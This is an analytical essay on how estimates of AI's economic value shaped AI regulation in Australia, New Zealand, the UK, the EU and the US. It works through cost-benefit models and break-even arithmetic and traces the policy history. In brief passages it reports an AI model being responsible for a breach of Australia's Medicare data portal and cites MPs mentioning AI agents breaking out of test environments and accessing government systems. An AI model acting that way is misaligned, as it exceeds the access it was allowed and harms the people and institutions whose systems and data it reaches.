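Jones's result changes if AI also helps people live longer, because both the benefit and the risk are then measured in years of life. Suppose AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and people value each future year 1% less than the one before. The value of their remaining life rises by a third, so they could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% for that gain alone. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would accept a much smaller risk, because extinction would prevent those generations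 from existing.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask a different question in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Their model has many sectors that can switch to a new technology, which is more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. People learn about the danger over time, and some sectors can't switch back after a disaster. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology once

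yearly gain > chance that it is dangerous × yearly chance of disaster if it is × loss from being unable to switch back

For example, a sector might gain 1 billion a year by adopting a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster in which the sector would lose 100 billion. The expected loss is 2 billion a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. If other sectors or countries use the technology for ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 8%. The expected loss is then 0.8 billion a year, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt it.

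Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption, because more is at stake when something goes wrong. A larger estimate of AI's economic value would then be a reason for more caution. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. Applying the same tax or rule to every sector helps, but it generally can't produce the best result, because a failure in a power grid does more damage than a failure in a film recommendation system.

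Neither model contains an estimate of how dangerous AI actually is. Readers have to supply that number themselves.

### A break-even example

A rule aimed at a rare disaster pays for itself if

cut in the yearly chance × loss from the event > yearly cost of the rule

The hypothetical two-point fall in adoption would cost Australia A$3.3 billion a year. If the disaster would cost A$330 billion, about an eighth of Australia's yearly GDP, the rule has to cut the disaster's yearly chance by one percentage point to offset that loss, since 1% of A$330 billion is A$3.3 billion.

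| Loss from the event | Cut in yearly chance needed |
|---|---|
| A$33 billion | 10 percentage points |
| A$330 billion | 1 percentage point |
| A$2,670 billion (a full year's GDP) | 0.12 percentage points |

Cutting the annual chance by one percentage point is a large reduction. Going from 2% to 1%, for example, would lower the risk over a decade from 18% to 10%. If the annual chance were only 0.5% to begin with, even a rule that eliminated it would not be worth A$3.3 billion on these grounds.

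There is too little experience so far to estimate the starting chance. Nothing on this scale has happened in the about four years since ChatGPT came out, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that rules out only a yearly chance above 53%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 2% would take 148 years without such an event, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

It is just as uncertain how much safety rules would reduce the risk. Testing the AI that Australian banks use might prevent a failure in those banks, but it would do little to stop someone abroad from launching an attack with a foreign model. Stricter duties on developers could reduce the risk of such an attack if developers followed them and the tests found the right problems. Such rules have not been in force long enough for anyone to know whether this would happen.

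Data on smaller incidents would make it easier to estimate the chance of a disaster. Australia's proposed AI safety regulator would require companies to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). If companies reported 50 serious incidents a year and one in 5,000 such incidents turned into a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster would be about 1%. The one-in-5,000 rate would still be a judgement, even with a measured number of incidents.

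The calculation is still worth doing because it requires people to state what they believe. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a A$330 billion disaster at 0.1% should reject the rule unless it has other benefits, while someone who puts it at 5% and thinks the rule would prevent a quarter of such disasters should support it.

### Benefits that the figures also leave out

The figures also leave out benefits, so adding only the missing harms would be misleading too. The Productivity Commission notes that official statistics tend to underestimate new products and improvements in quality, especially when they are free. If free AI services added as much unmeasured growth as free digital content may have added in the United States, 0.11 percentage points a year, people would be better off by about 1.1% of GDP after ten years. That is more than the 0.72% loss in Acemoglu's calculation. For Australia,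 1.1% of GDP is about A$29 billion a year.

Some benefits are hard to price for the same reason as privacy. The Commission describes rangers in the Northern Territory who use AI to find drifting fishing nets in drone footage, and cites an OECD study that identified 142 AI tools with the potential to help people with disabilities work. GDP would reflect the jobs but not the value of keeping turtles from drowning in the nets.

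The largest omission may be AI's contribution to science. AlphaFold, trained on 170,000 known protein structures, can predict in minutes a structure that used to take researchers months or years to determine. If that leads to a treatment that gives retired people ten more healthy years, little of the gain will show up in GDP, and none of it may if the treatment is cheap.

Delaying such benefits can lead to deaths. In a hypothetical case, a new rule holds back a diagnostic system for six months of testing. If the system works, it would save 200 lives a year, so the delay leads to 100 deaths. If it has a hidden flaw that the tests would find, and that would otherwise kill 400 people before anyone noticed, the delay prevents those 400 deaths. Testing therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of such a flaw is above 20%. A shorter test, or one that runs while a few hospitals already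 use the system under supervision, would lower that threshold.

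## How the figures entered the debate in Australia and New Zealand

Evidence that a figure influenced a decision is strongest when the document that sets the policy cites the figure as a reason for it (a stated reason). It is weaker when people who wanted the decision cited the figure to those who made it (use in advocacy). It is weakest when the figure only appeared around the same time (coincidence), because a government can publish a headline figure and shelve a safety rule in the same month without one having caused the other.

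Ministers may pick a figure to justify a choice they have already made, so even a stated reason can mislead. A figure may also have persuaded a minister even though officials left it out of the published text. The grades rank only the evidence in the public record because outsiders have no other evidence.

### The guardrails proposal and the Commission's first reply

In August 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published ten voluntary guardrails based on international risk-management standards. A month later it proposed making almost the same ten compulsory for high-risk AI. The tenth changed most, from consulting affected people to undergoing an assessment that certifies compliance. The department said the proposal would give businesses "greater regulatory certainty".

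It offered three ways to write the duties into law. Parliament could amend the laws of each sector one at a time, pass a framework law with common definitions and adjust existing laws to match, or pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

The Productivity Commission's October 2024 submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*, rejected an AI Act. It argued that a court's interpretation of such an Act in a competition case would not apply neatly to health care or consumer protection. The Commission saw advantages in regulating sector by sector and was willing to consider a framework law. It wrote of general-purpose models that "it is better to wait and see how the technology develops".

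The Commission's submission to the department gives no dollar estimate of AI's value, although the Commission had cited the technology industry's figure of up to A$115 billion to a Senate inquiry earlier that year. The Commission wrote only that AI has "significant productive potential" and that regulation should "enable AI adoption, not stifle it".

### How the A$116 billion met the call for a pause

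In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission for five inquiries into raising productivity, one of them on data and digital technology. The Commission therefore considered the guardrails again as part of an effort to increase growth. In its interim report of August 2025, it recommended that "steps to mandate the guardrails should be paused" until agencies had finished reviewing existing law.

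In the executive summary, the expected 4.3% gain in labour productivity is followed immediately by a warning that bad rules "could stifle the adoption and development of AI" and reduce what Australians gain from it. The dollar amount appears in a box in the chapter on AI, not in the summary or the recommendations. The reasons for the pause come several pages after the box and are about duplication.

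The Productivity Commission's media release put the $116 billion estimate directly before its advice on regulation, and news reports linked the two more closely. ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers, reported that the Commission wanted the pause, and AI laws only as a last resort, given AI's "potential economic benefits". It gave the estimate in the next paragraph. The technology news site InnovationAus reported that the Commission was seeking a stay on AI rules "to unlock $116bn", which implied that the whole amount depended on the pause. The Commission never wrote that, but its release made it easy to interpret the estimate that way.

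Capital Brief noted that the report came out shortly before the Economic Reform Roundtable, which Chalmers was hosting in Canberra later in August, and that observers expected the report's recommendations to inform the discussion. The Treasurer received the figure and the call for a pause in one document, from an adviser he had commissioned, which makes this a clear use of the figure in advocacy. The government did not decide what to do about the guardrails until December.

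### The Commission's case for starting with existing law

The Commission wants each agency to begin with a gap analysis. Officials ask how people use AI in their field, how much risk it adds compared with what would happen without it, who can control that risk, and whether a current law already deals with it. In the final report, the Productivity Commission describes four kinds of gap they might find:

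- AI creates a harm or makes a rare one common. Faking a sexual image used to be difficult and costly. In 2024 parliament banned sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake.
- The wording of a law may not reach AI. The Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law may need amending, so that it is clear which company in an AI supply chain owes what to the customer.
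- The law applies, but AI makes breaches much more likely, as with fraud. Better enforcement or heavier penalties may be enough.
- The law applies, but nobody can establish who is liable. If a model's inner workings are opaque, an injured person may be unable to show what caused the harm.

If a gap remains after agencies have adjusted existing law, the Commission prefers new rules that do not mention a particular technology. A ban on discriminatory hiring, for example, applies whether an employer relies on AI, a spreadsheet or personal prejudice. If the ban covered only AI, it would not apply to the other two cases and would go out of date when the tools changed.

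The Commission concedes that this does not always work, citing cars as an example. Importers have to show that a car model meets national design rules before anyone can drive it on Australian roads, because the government judged that general laws would not protect people from defective vehicles. Supporters of compulsory testing for advanced AI could use the same example, because an AI model with a hidden fault that reaches millions of users at once is more like a car with bad brakes than like one employer's hiring decision.

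The Commission's most practical argument is that the guardrails would duplicate existing rules. A maker of AI-based medical devices already meets rules that closely resemble all ten guardrails, and would have had to prove compliance twice. In its final report, the Commission added that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and risk planning, and so don't directly prevent harm. This objection is weaker, because the medical-device rules, which the Commission presents as a success, must also regulate processes if they resemble the guardrails so closely.

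It also argues that Australia imports most of its AI and should follow international rules instead of inventing its own, but there are no agreed rules to follow. In its interim report, the Commission called AI-specific regulation "relatively rare globally". For the final report, it counted again, weighting OECD members by GDP and treating American states separately. Places with broad AI laws made up 35% of the weighted total, those with narrow ones 16%, and those with none 49%. The Commission described this as a lack of consensus.

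### What still needs a number

The Commission made most of this case in its October 2024 submission without any figure like the A$116 billion, which is good evidence that most of the case doesn't depend on it. For example, comparing the two legal texts would show whether medical-device law duplicates the guardrails, and whether consumer law covers a chatbot depends on a definition.

The Commission's position that AI-specific law should be a "last resort" needs numbers to support it, because it goes further than checking existing law for gaps first. When officials review a law and are still unsure whether it covers a certain harm, they could make either of two mistakes. Passing an unnecessary law would impose needless costs on firms and may lead them to drop useful systems, while waiting when a new law is needed would let people get hurt in the meantime. Treating legislation as a last resort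 assumes that the first mistake usually does more harm. A large estimate of AI's value doesn't measure the harm from either mistake, though it may seem to support that assumption.

### Objections to waiting

The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions on the interim report as a whole. It lists ten companies and industry groups that favoured delaying the guardrails, 14 participants that disagreed, and three that supported the gap analyses but had reservations about a pause.

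The most constructive alternative came from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025) proposed a fast, high-level gap analysis to guide reform of the most important existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that officials would then be designing the guardrails without knowing which gaps they had to fill. This is a fair objection to writing the final text of a law, but a weaker one to preparing for it. For instance, officials could have settled the threshold for general-purpose models while other agencies carried out their reviews.

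ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply. An overarching law could require developers to keep the records a court would need. The Commission answered that the guardrails would be unnecessary where liability is already clear and might be insufficient elsewhere. The two arguments are compatible, since a duty to keep records would help some injured people without resolving every case.

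The safety group Good Ancestors, which works on policy for large-scale risks, told the Commission that AI could make terrorist attacks easier and that development was outpacing regulators. It opposed the delay, as did Global Shield Australia, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. Reviews by individual regulators are least suited to dangers of this kind. A medicines regulator can check medical devices and a treasury can check consumer law, but neither is responsible for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

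The approach also depends on regulators having the staff to carry it out. Two participants, the Australian Research Data Commons and the technology industry group DIGI, asked for more resources for regulators. The 2024–25 federal budget had set aside just under A$40 million over five years, or less than A$8 million a year on average, for policies and capability on safe AI, including work to clarify existing laws.

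MEAA, the journalists' and performers' union, objected to the economics. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity "trickles down" to wages "increasingly tenuous". The A$116 billion is a total, and the model behind it does not show how much would go to workers. But the union was criticising productivity as a goal, which does little to show that the guardrails would have shared the gains more fairly. The union also rejected the pause and was "dismayed" by the Commission's resistance to laws that would protect creative workers from "AI theft", according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*.

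### What companies wrote about uncertainty

The Commission's Australian evidence that the prospect of regulation was already slowing investment came from industry submissions. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know whether and when the guardrails would go ahead, who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk, and what would count as high-risk. The health company Montu reported hesitancy because guidelines and liability were unclear.

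These statements support clearer rules at least as much as fewer rules. The government would have answered all of MYOB's questions by finishing the guardrails, and Montu warned that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". The Commission responded that a new law would also create uncertainty until courts had tested it, whereas a firm commitment to existing law would let companies rule out a costly AI Act. None of the three said how much investment it had held back, at least in the passages the Commission cites.

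The Commission also cites 16 organisations, among them Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, whose submissions showed that they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. Making the guardrails compulsory would have added little to such firms' costs, apart from the work of proving compliance, and little to their safety. Most of the effect would have been on firms that don't test their systems, and the submissions contain little information about those firms.

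### The National AI Plan

The government announced in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), published in December, that Australia would rely on its "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks", with each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators, but the plan gave it no power to impose duties. The ministers kept the option of further laws if needed.

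The plan does not mention the A$116 billion or the mandatory guardrails, and none of its ten references is to the Commission. Its large figures are for investment, such as company plans for data centres that could exceed A$100 billion. It gives flexibility and regulators' expertise as its reasons for using existing law. On safety and growth, it says Australia cannot seize AI's economic opportunities "if people do not trust it", which is the opposite of the Commission's warning. According to Startup Daily, the minister for industry, Tim Ayres, said the plan should build public trust while keeping barriers to innovation low.

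The evidence shows only that advocates used the figure, not that it influenced the decision to drop the guardrails. There is stronger evidence that the Commission's legal reasoning had an influence, because the plan follows it closely. But the similarity doesn't prove it, since the Commission had been publishing the same argument since January 2024, and banks and software companies were making it too. The government also did not accept every argument for growth. In the same plan, it ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which some technology companies had wanted for training AI.

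Critics noticed at once that the plan omitted the guardrails. The University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* said the guardrails proposal had been officially abandoned and that the decision was out of step with public opinion. One expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, accepted that overly strict rules could slow adoption but objected that the plan left safety to the last three of its nine actions.

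The Commission's final report came too late to affect the plan. It is dated 10 December, and the law firm Mallesons' page *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* gives its release date as 19 December. With the guardrails already abandoned, the Commission dropped its recommendation to pause them and instead listed them, alongside the EU's AI Act, as an example of law to use only as a last resort. In the summary, the warning about regulation again directly follows the productivity estimate. The Commission also softened a heading about regulation that risked forfeiting AI's benefits, changing "burdensome" in August to "unnecessarily burdensome" in December.

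### The return of binding rules in 2026

Less than a year later, the government announced a law specifically for AI. A breach of the Medicare data portal in June 2026 prompted the move. OpenAI reported that one of its models was responsible, and in September ministers ordered a rapid review. On 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by their models, and another concerned criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

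The new duties would apply to frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the duties include risk assessments, security controls, third-party evaluations, incident reports and regular disclosure of safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce them. The announcement does not cover hospitals, banks or employers that use AI in high-risk settings, so that part of the guardrails remains shelved. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had not set a date for the bill.

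The estimated value of AI had not fallen by then. The consultancy EY had published its own figure of A$116 billion only three months earlier, but this did not stop the same government from proposing binding rules once it had a concrete incident to respond to. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the decision came amid global unease after a string of hacking incidents involving AI companies. The government also said the duties would help the economy by building trust and attracting investment.

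Both sides of the earlier argument can cite this outcome as support. The Commission had advised waiting for real risks to emerge and then addressing them, which is roughly what happened. Its critics had warned that harm would come first, and it did. Nobody can tell whether testing under the 2024 proposal would have prevented the breach, because the government never decided which models to cover.

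### New Zealand's NZ$76 billion

New Zealand published its first national AI strategy in July 2025, a month before the Australian interim report. Its headline figure of NZ$76 billion a year by 2038 comes from a 2024 report by Microsoft and Accenture, the companies also behind Australia's A$115 billion figure. The estimate covers only generative AI and amounts to about 15% of New Zealand's GDP. Relative to the size of the economy, that is more than three times the Productivity Commission's estimate for all AI in Australia, although the New Zealand figure is for a date a few years later.

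According to the strategy, AI could add NZ$76 billion, but New Zealand firms are slow to adopt it, so the government should remove barriers and give businesses confidence to invest. It includes a light-touch approach to regulation, based on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law, as one way to do this. As in Australia, nobody estimated how much a stricter law would reduce that sum.

This is a stated reason, the strongest grade, at least for the policy of promoting AI. The figure is less convincing as a cause of light regulation, because the cabinet had already settled on a light-touch approach in 2024, a year before the strategy appeared. New Zealand also had no counterpart to the guardrails proposal that the figure could be used against, and the Productivity Commission lists the country among those where no government has put an AI-specific bill before parliament.

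Comparing the two countries also provides a limited test of the claim that AI laws explain slow adoption. A 2024 Deloitte survey of employees and students, which the Commission cites, found that Australians used AI less than New Zealanders did. Neither country had an AI-specific law, so such a law can't explain the difference, though the prospect of one in Australia may have contributed.

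## How the figures entered the debate in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States

British ministers have used headline figures mostly to argue for spending on AI and for training people to use it. The main exception is the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for suspending some regulations during trials, which the government announced alongside a figure of £140 billion. When ministers explained why they would not pass a general law on AI safety, they cited fear of losing access to American models rather than the headline figures.

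### The British law that kept slipping

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Six months after Labour won the election, the new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included the £400 billion figure from Google's report. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, considered Britain's light approach to regulation a strength and warned that ineffective rules could hold back adoption, but he also thought that well-designed rules could speed it up. His 50 recommendations included more AI expertise for regulators, continued support for the government's AI safety institute, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. He did not recommend dropping the promised law.

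Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the plan to the House of Commons in January 2025. The large sums in his opening statement were for investment, with £25 billion since the election and another £14 billion that week (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also talked about computing power, data centres and skills. The Conservative spokesman, Alan Mak, praised his own party for keeping Britain out of the EU's "anti-growth regulatory regime". The Liberal Democrat spokeswoman, Victoria Collins, argued that a loss of public confidence would be the biggest obstacle to AI. Kyle agreed that people who don't feel safe will not explore what AI can do.

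The promised law did not follow. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned bills, "notably omitted" one on AI. The £400 billion figure and the missing bill date from the same period, but that shows only coincidence, the weakest of the three grades of evidence.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the government's position to the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He pointed out that the AI Security Institute, as the safety institute is now called, tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, although the companies have no legal duty to allow it. He knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by law. He asked why Britain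 should replace an arrangement that worked, but he did not rule out putting it into law later.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, was not reassured. He said the institute had so little time for testing that it could not verify the final configuration of one OpenAI model and had only interim results for two Anthropic models. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, but accepted that Britain could not stop their release.

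In October Narayan made a different argument, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", saying that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made developing a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

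The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, returned to the question of access on 6 December 2026, telling the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the most advanced models and that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to models if a new regulator were created. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that dealing with those risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

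His argument is about opportunity cost, so a headline figure could help measure what is at stake. Suppose a law led American companies to release every new model in Britain three months late, and this delayed all the gains from AI by the same amount. In the government's medium scenario, AI adds £117 billion in 2030 and adoption grows by about 25% a year, so Britain would lose up to about £6 billion that year. Ministers would then have to multiply that loss by the chance that companies would react this way. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss would be about £0.6 billion. Companies that withheld their models would also lose British customers, which makes a long boycott less likely than a short delay.

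### The AI Growth Lab and the £140 billion

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence, it could work like this:

1. Parliament lets ministers create sandboxes and lists the rules that they may never relax.
2. Ministers set up a sandbox for one kind of use, such as AI in planning decisions.
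3. A firm receives a licence that changes or suspends particular rules for a limited time and sets safeguards in their place.
4. Supervisors monitor the trial and can end it at any point.
5. If it succeeds, ministers can make the change permanent by secondary legislation, which is faster than a new act of Parliament.

Near the start of its case, DSIT wrote that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion a year by 2030 "if fully realised". It then argued that outdated rules could constrain growth. The UK government's press release, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, gave only the upper figure of £140 billion. Its next sentence presented the Lab as a way to test AI products "hindered by regulation" and so drive adoption and growth.

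In November 2025 a parliamentarian asked what assessment the government had made of the Lab's effect on economic growth. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the House of Lords, began her answer with the estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion for AI adoption as a whole (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For the Lab, she cited only an early analysis suggesting that lifting unnecessary legal barriers "could unlock billions of pounds of GVA by 2035".

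DSIT did that analysis internally, using case studies from legal services and planning. It did not say whether the figure was a yearly amount or a total. Even £9 billion a year would be only about 6% of £140 billion, and it would come five years later. At least one respondent credited the Lab with the whole £140 billion. BILETA, an association of British and Irish specialists in technology law, supported the Lab "as a mechanism to unlock an estimated £140 billion" by 2030. If specialists read the government's documents this way, other readers probably did too.

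Baroness Lloyd also cited an earlier sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. Participating firms received 6.6 times as much investment as other firms. DSIT inferred from this comparison that companies in the Lab should receive 6.6 times more than they would "without sandboxing". But a regulator chooses which firms to admit. Suppose investors were already going to put £6.6 million into each of the ten most promising start-ups and £1 million into each of the others. If the regulator admits those ten, each will receive 6.6 times as much as each of the others even if the sandbox has no effect.

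DSIT proposed "red lines" that the Lab could not cross, including safety provisions, consumer protection, workers' rights, fundamental rights and intellectual property. Yet one of its main examples of a possible pilot involves changing a safety rule. British radiation law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including its interpretation. DSIT suggests that the Lab could pilot changes to this law so that AI could read scans without a clinician checking every result. The two are consistent only if the red lines protect the level of safety rather than the particular rule, and DSIT did not define them that precisely.

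Radiology is still a good example of an argument for changing a rule, because the evidence is about that rule. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) reported that nearly 750,000 scans had waited more than four weeks for a result in the past year. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7% a year, while the number of radiologists is growing by 3.9%. At those rates, each radiologist will have 16% more scans to read in five years. Someone could weigh the harm from these delays against the harm from errors that unsupervised AI would make, without knowing what AI is worth to the whole economy.

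The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in that King's Speech, contains sandbox powers that would let ministers relax existing rules for trials of AI, medicines, autonomous ships and other technologies. The government said that the bill "is not about deregulation". The briefing's key facts about the bill leave out the £140 billion figure. They give AI's contribution to GDP in 2025 as £11.8 billion, which is probably the output of AI companies rather than the gain to everyone who uses AI. They also report that nearly a third of the leaders of AI start-ups are considering leaving Britain because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints". This figure combines two problems that need different solutions. In July the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that he expected AI to feature "pretty heavily" in the sandboxes. According to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes*, the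 AI Growth Lab will bring several regulators together to test products that fall under more than one of them.

The Lab is the strongest British evidence that the figures influenced policy. The government's proposal to relax rules gave the headline figure as part of the reason for doing so. But that figure covers AI adoption as a whole, so it cannot explain why the government chose a sandbox.

### Spending on adoption

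The government has also tried to raise adoption without changing any rules. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), a letter to a House of Lords committee, lists up to £100 million for buying chips from British start-ups, almost £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI, up to £250 million for computing and up to £137 million for AI in science. If none of these overlap, they come to just under £1 billion. The letter mentions no headline figure. The largest sum in it is £24.25 billion in private investment that companies had promised within a month.

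Such programmes address obstacles that the Lab leaves in place. The Royal Statistical Society agreed in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* that the Lab would make AI easier to develop and adopt, but named skills gaps and unready data among the most significant barriers. DSIT had cited a survey in which 60% of businesses called regulation a barrier to AI adoption. The businesses surveyed had answered a government call for evidence, so firms with complaints about regulation may have been more likely to take part. A firm can also face several barriers at once, so removing one may change little.

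McDougall told MPs that many small firms did not use Help to Grow, an earlier scheme that offered them money towards new technology, because they had no help choosing or installing the products. He also said that firms' use of AI was widespread but often shallow, partly because people were unsure how far to trust it.

Headline figures fit this kind of policy better because they measure what the spending is supposed to increase, but they don't show that a particular programme is worth its cost. To justify £250 million for computing, the government would need to estimate how much research or business that computing makes possible, as it estimated a separate benefit for its training programme.

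### The same estimate as an argument for a safety law

In November 2026 a committee of MPs used the OECD range to argue for binding rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) opens with the estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The MPs equated this to up to £38 billion in extra output each year and an economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years".

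This is a third British figure of £400 billion. Public First's is for 2030, BCG's is a total over ten years, and the committee's is a yearly amount at the end of ten years. The committee's figure can be reconstructed from current GDP of about £2.9 trillion. An extra 1.3% of that is £38 billion, and an extra 1.3% of growth a year for ten years makes the economy 13.8% larger, which is £400 billion.

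The committee then argued that AI will spread only if people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust, with AI agents breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems. The MPs identified ten gaps in British law and recommended ways to fill them, including legal powers to test models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a model's release. The committee thus used the range to argue that missing rules hold back growth, a year after the government had used it to make the same argument about outdated rules.

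Neither side measured how a safety law would affect AI adoption. In the government's medium scenario, each percentage point of adoption in 2030 is worth about £6 billion a year, but the OECD range contains no evidence on whether such a law would raise or lower adoption.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses, similarly found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that ministers had focused on the benefits for growth, although they had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. This is better evidence that the goal of growth shaped policy than that any particular estimate did.

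The government has not rejected all binding powers. In October 2026 it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to assess the bill's new protections against the evidence they heard, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Reynolds had warned in December that Britain could lose access to American models if it made testing a legal duty, and a legal power to inspect the models' makers might have the same effect. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

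### Savings and delay in the European Union

The most influential economic document in the EU's debate is *The future of European competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published in September 2024 at the European Commission's request. He estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year in areas including clean energy, defence and digital technology. The figure did not measure AI's value. He also counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

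Technology companies supplied figures for AI itself. The month Draghi's report came out, Meta and other firms published an open letter claiming that advanced open models could add hundreds of billions of euros to the European economy. They also cited research that generative AI could raise world GDP by 10% in a decade, and wrote that Europeans should not be denied that growth. They mainly complained that privacy regulators had left it unclear which data companies could use to train models. By then, Google already had Public First's figure of €1.2 trillion for the EU.

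In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The final amendment of 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. It also banned nudification apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

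The Commission estimated that the proposed package would save businesses and public bodies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also changes rules on data, cookies and reports of cyber incidents, so only part of the saving comes from the AI Act. Spread over three years, the saving is about 0.01% of the EU's GDP a year. It is far smaller than Google's €1.2 trillion figure, but it is the right kind of number for the decision because it estimates the effect of changing the rules, even though it covers only compliance costs.

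The Commission postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards setting out how firms could comply were late. Without them, a company might pay for one kind of test in 2026 and learn in 2027 that it needed another. This is a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't explain why the final law has fixed dates, since the standards could be ready before or after them.

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the package, calling it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism was about privacy, but the delay to the AI Act can also harm people. Someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects in early 2027, for example, will not have the protections they would have had under the original timetable. The Commission published a staff paper on the expected savings instead of a full impact assessment, and did not estimate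 the cost of such harm.

The EU gave the saving on administration as a reason for the change. Companies cited the much larger estimates of AI's value in their advocacy and eventually got some of what they wanted. The late standards would have been a reason for delay even without those estimates.

### The campaign against state laws in the United States

The American dispute has largely been over who should regulate AI. States such as California passed their own AI laws while Congress failed to agree on a national one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

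President Donald Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. In the order, he credited his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments". That figure mostly reflects companies' plans to build data centres and factories, not estimates of productivity gains.

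The order's main argument was that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. How hard depends on how much the rules differ. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to meet its first state's AI law. If the other 49 states have the same requirements and each needs only $2,000 of paperwork, the total is $198,000. If each requires its own $30,000 audit, the total is $1.57 million. A single national law would remove most of that extra cost even if it were as strict as California's, so the argument supports uniform rules but not weaker ones.

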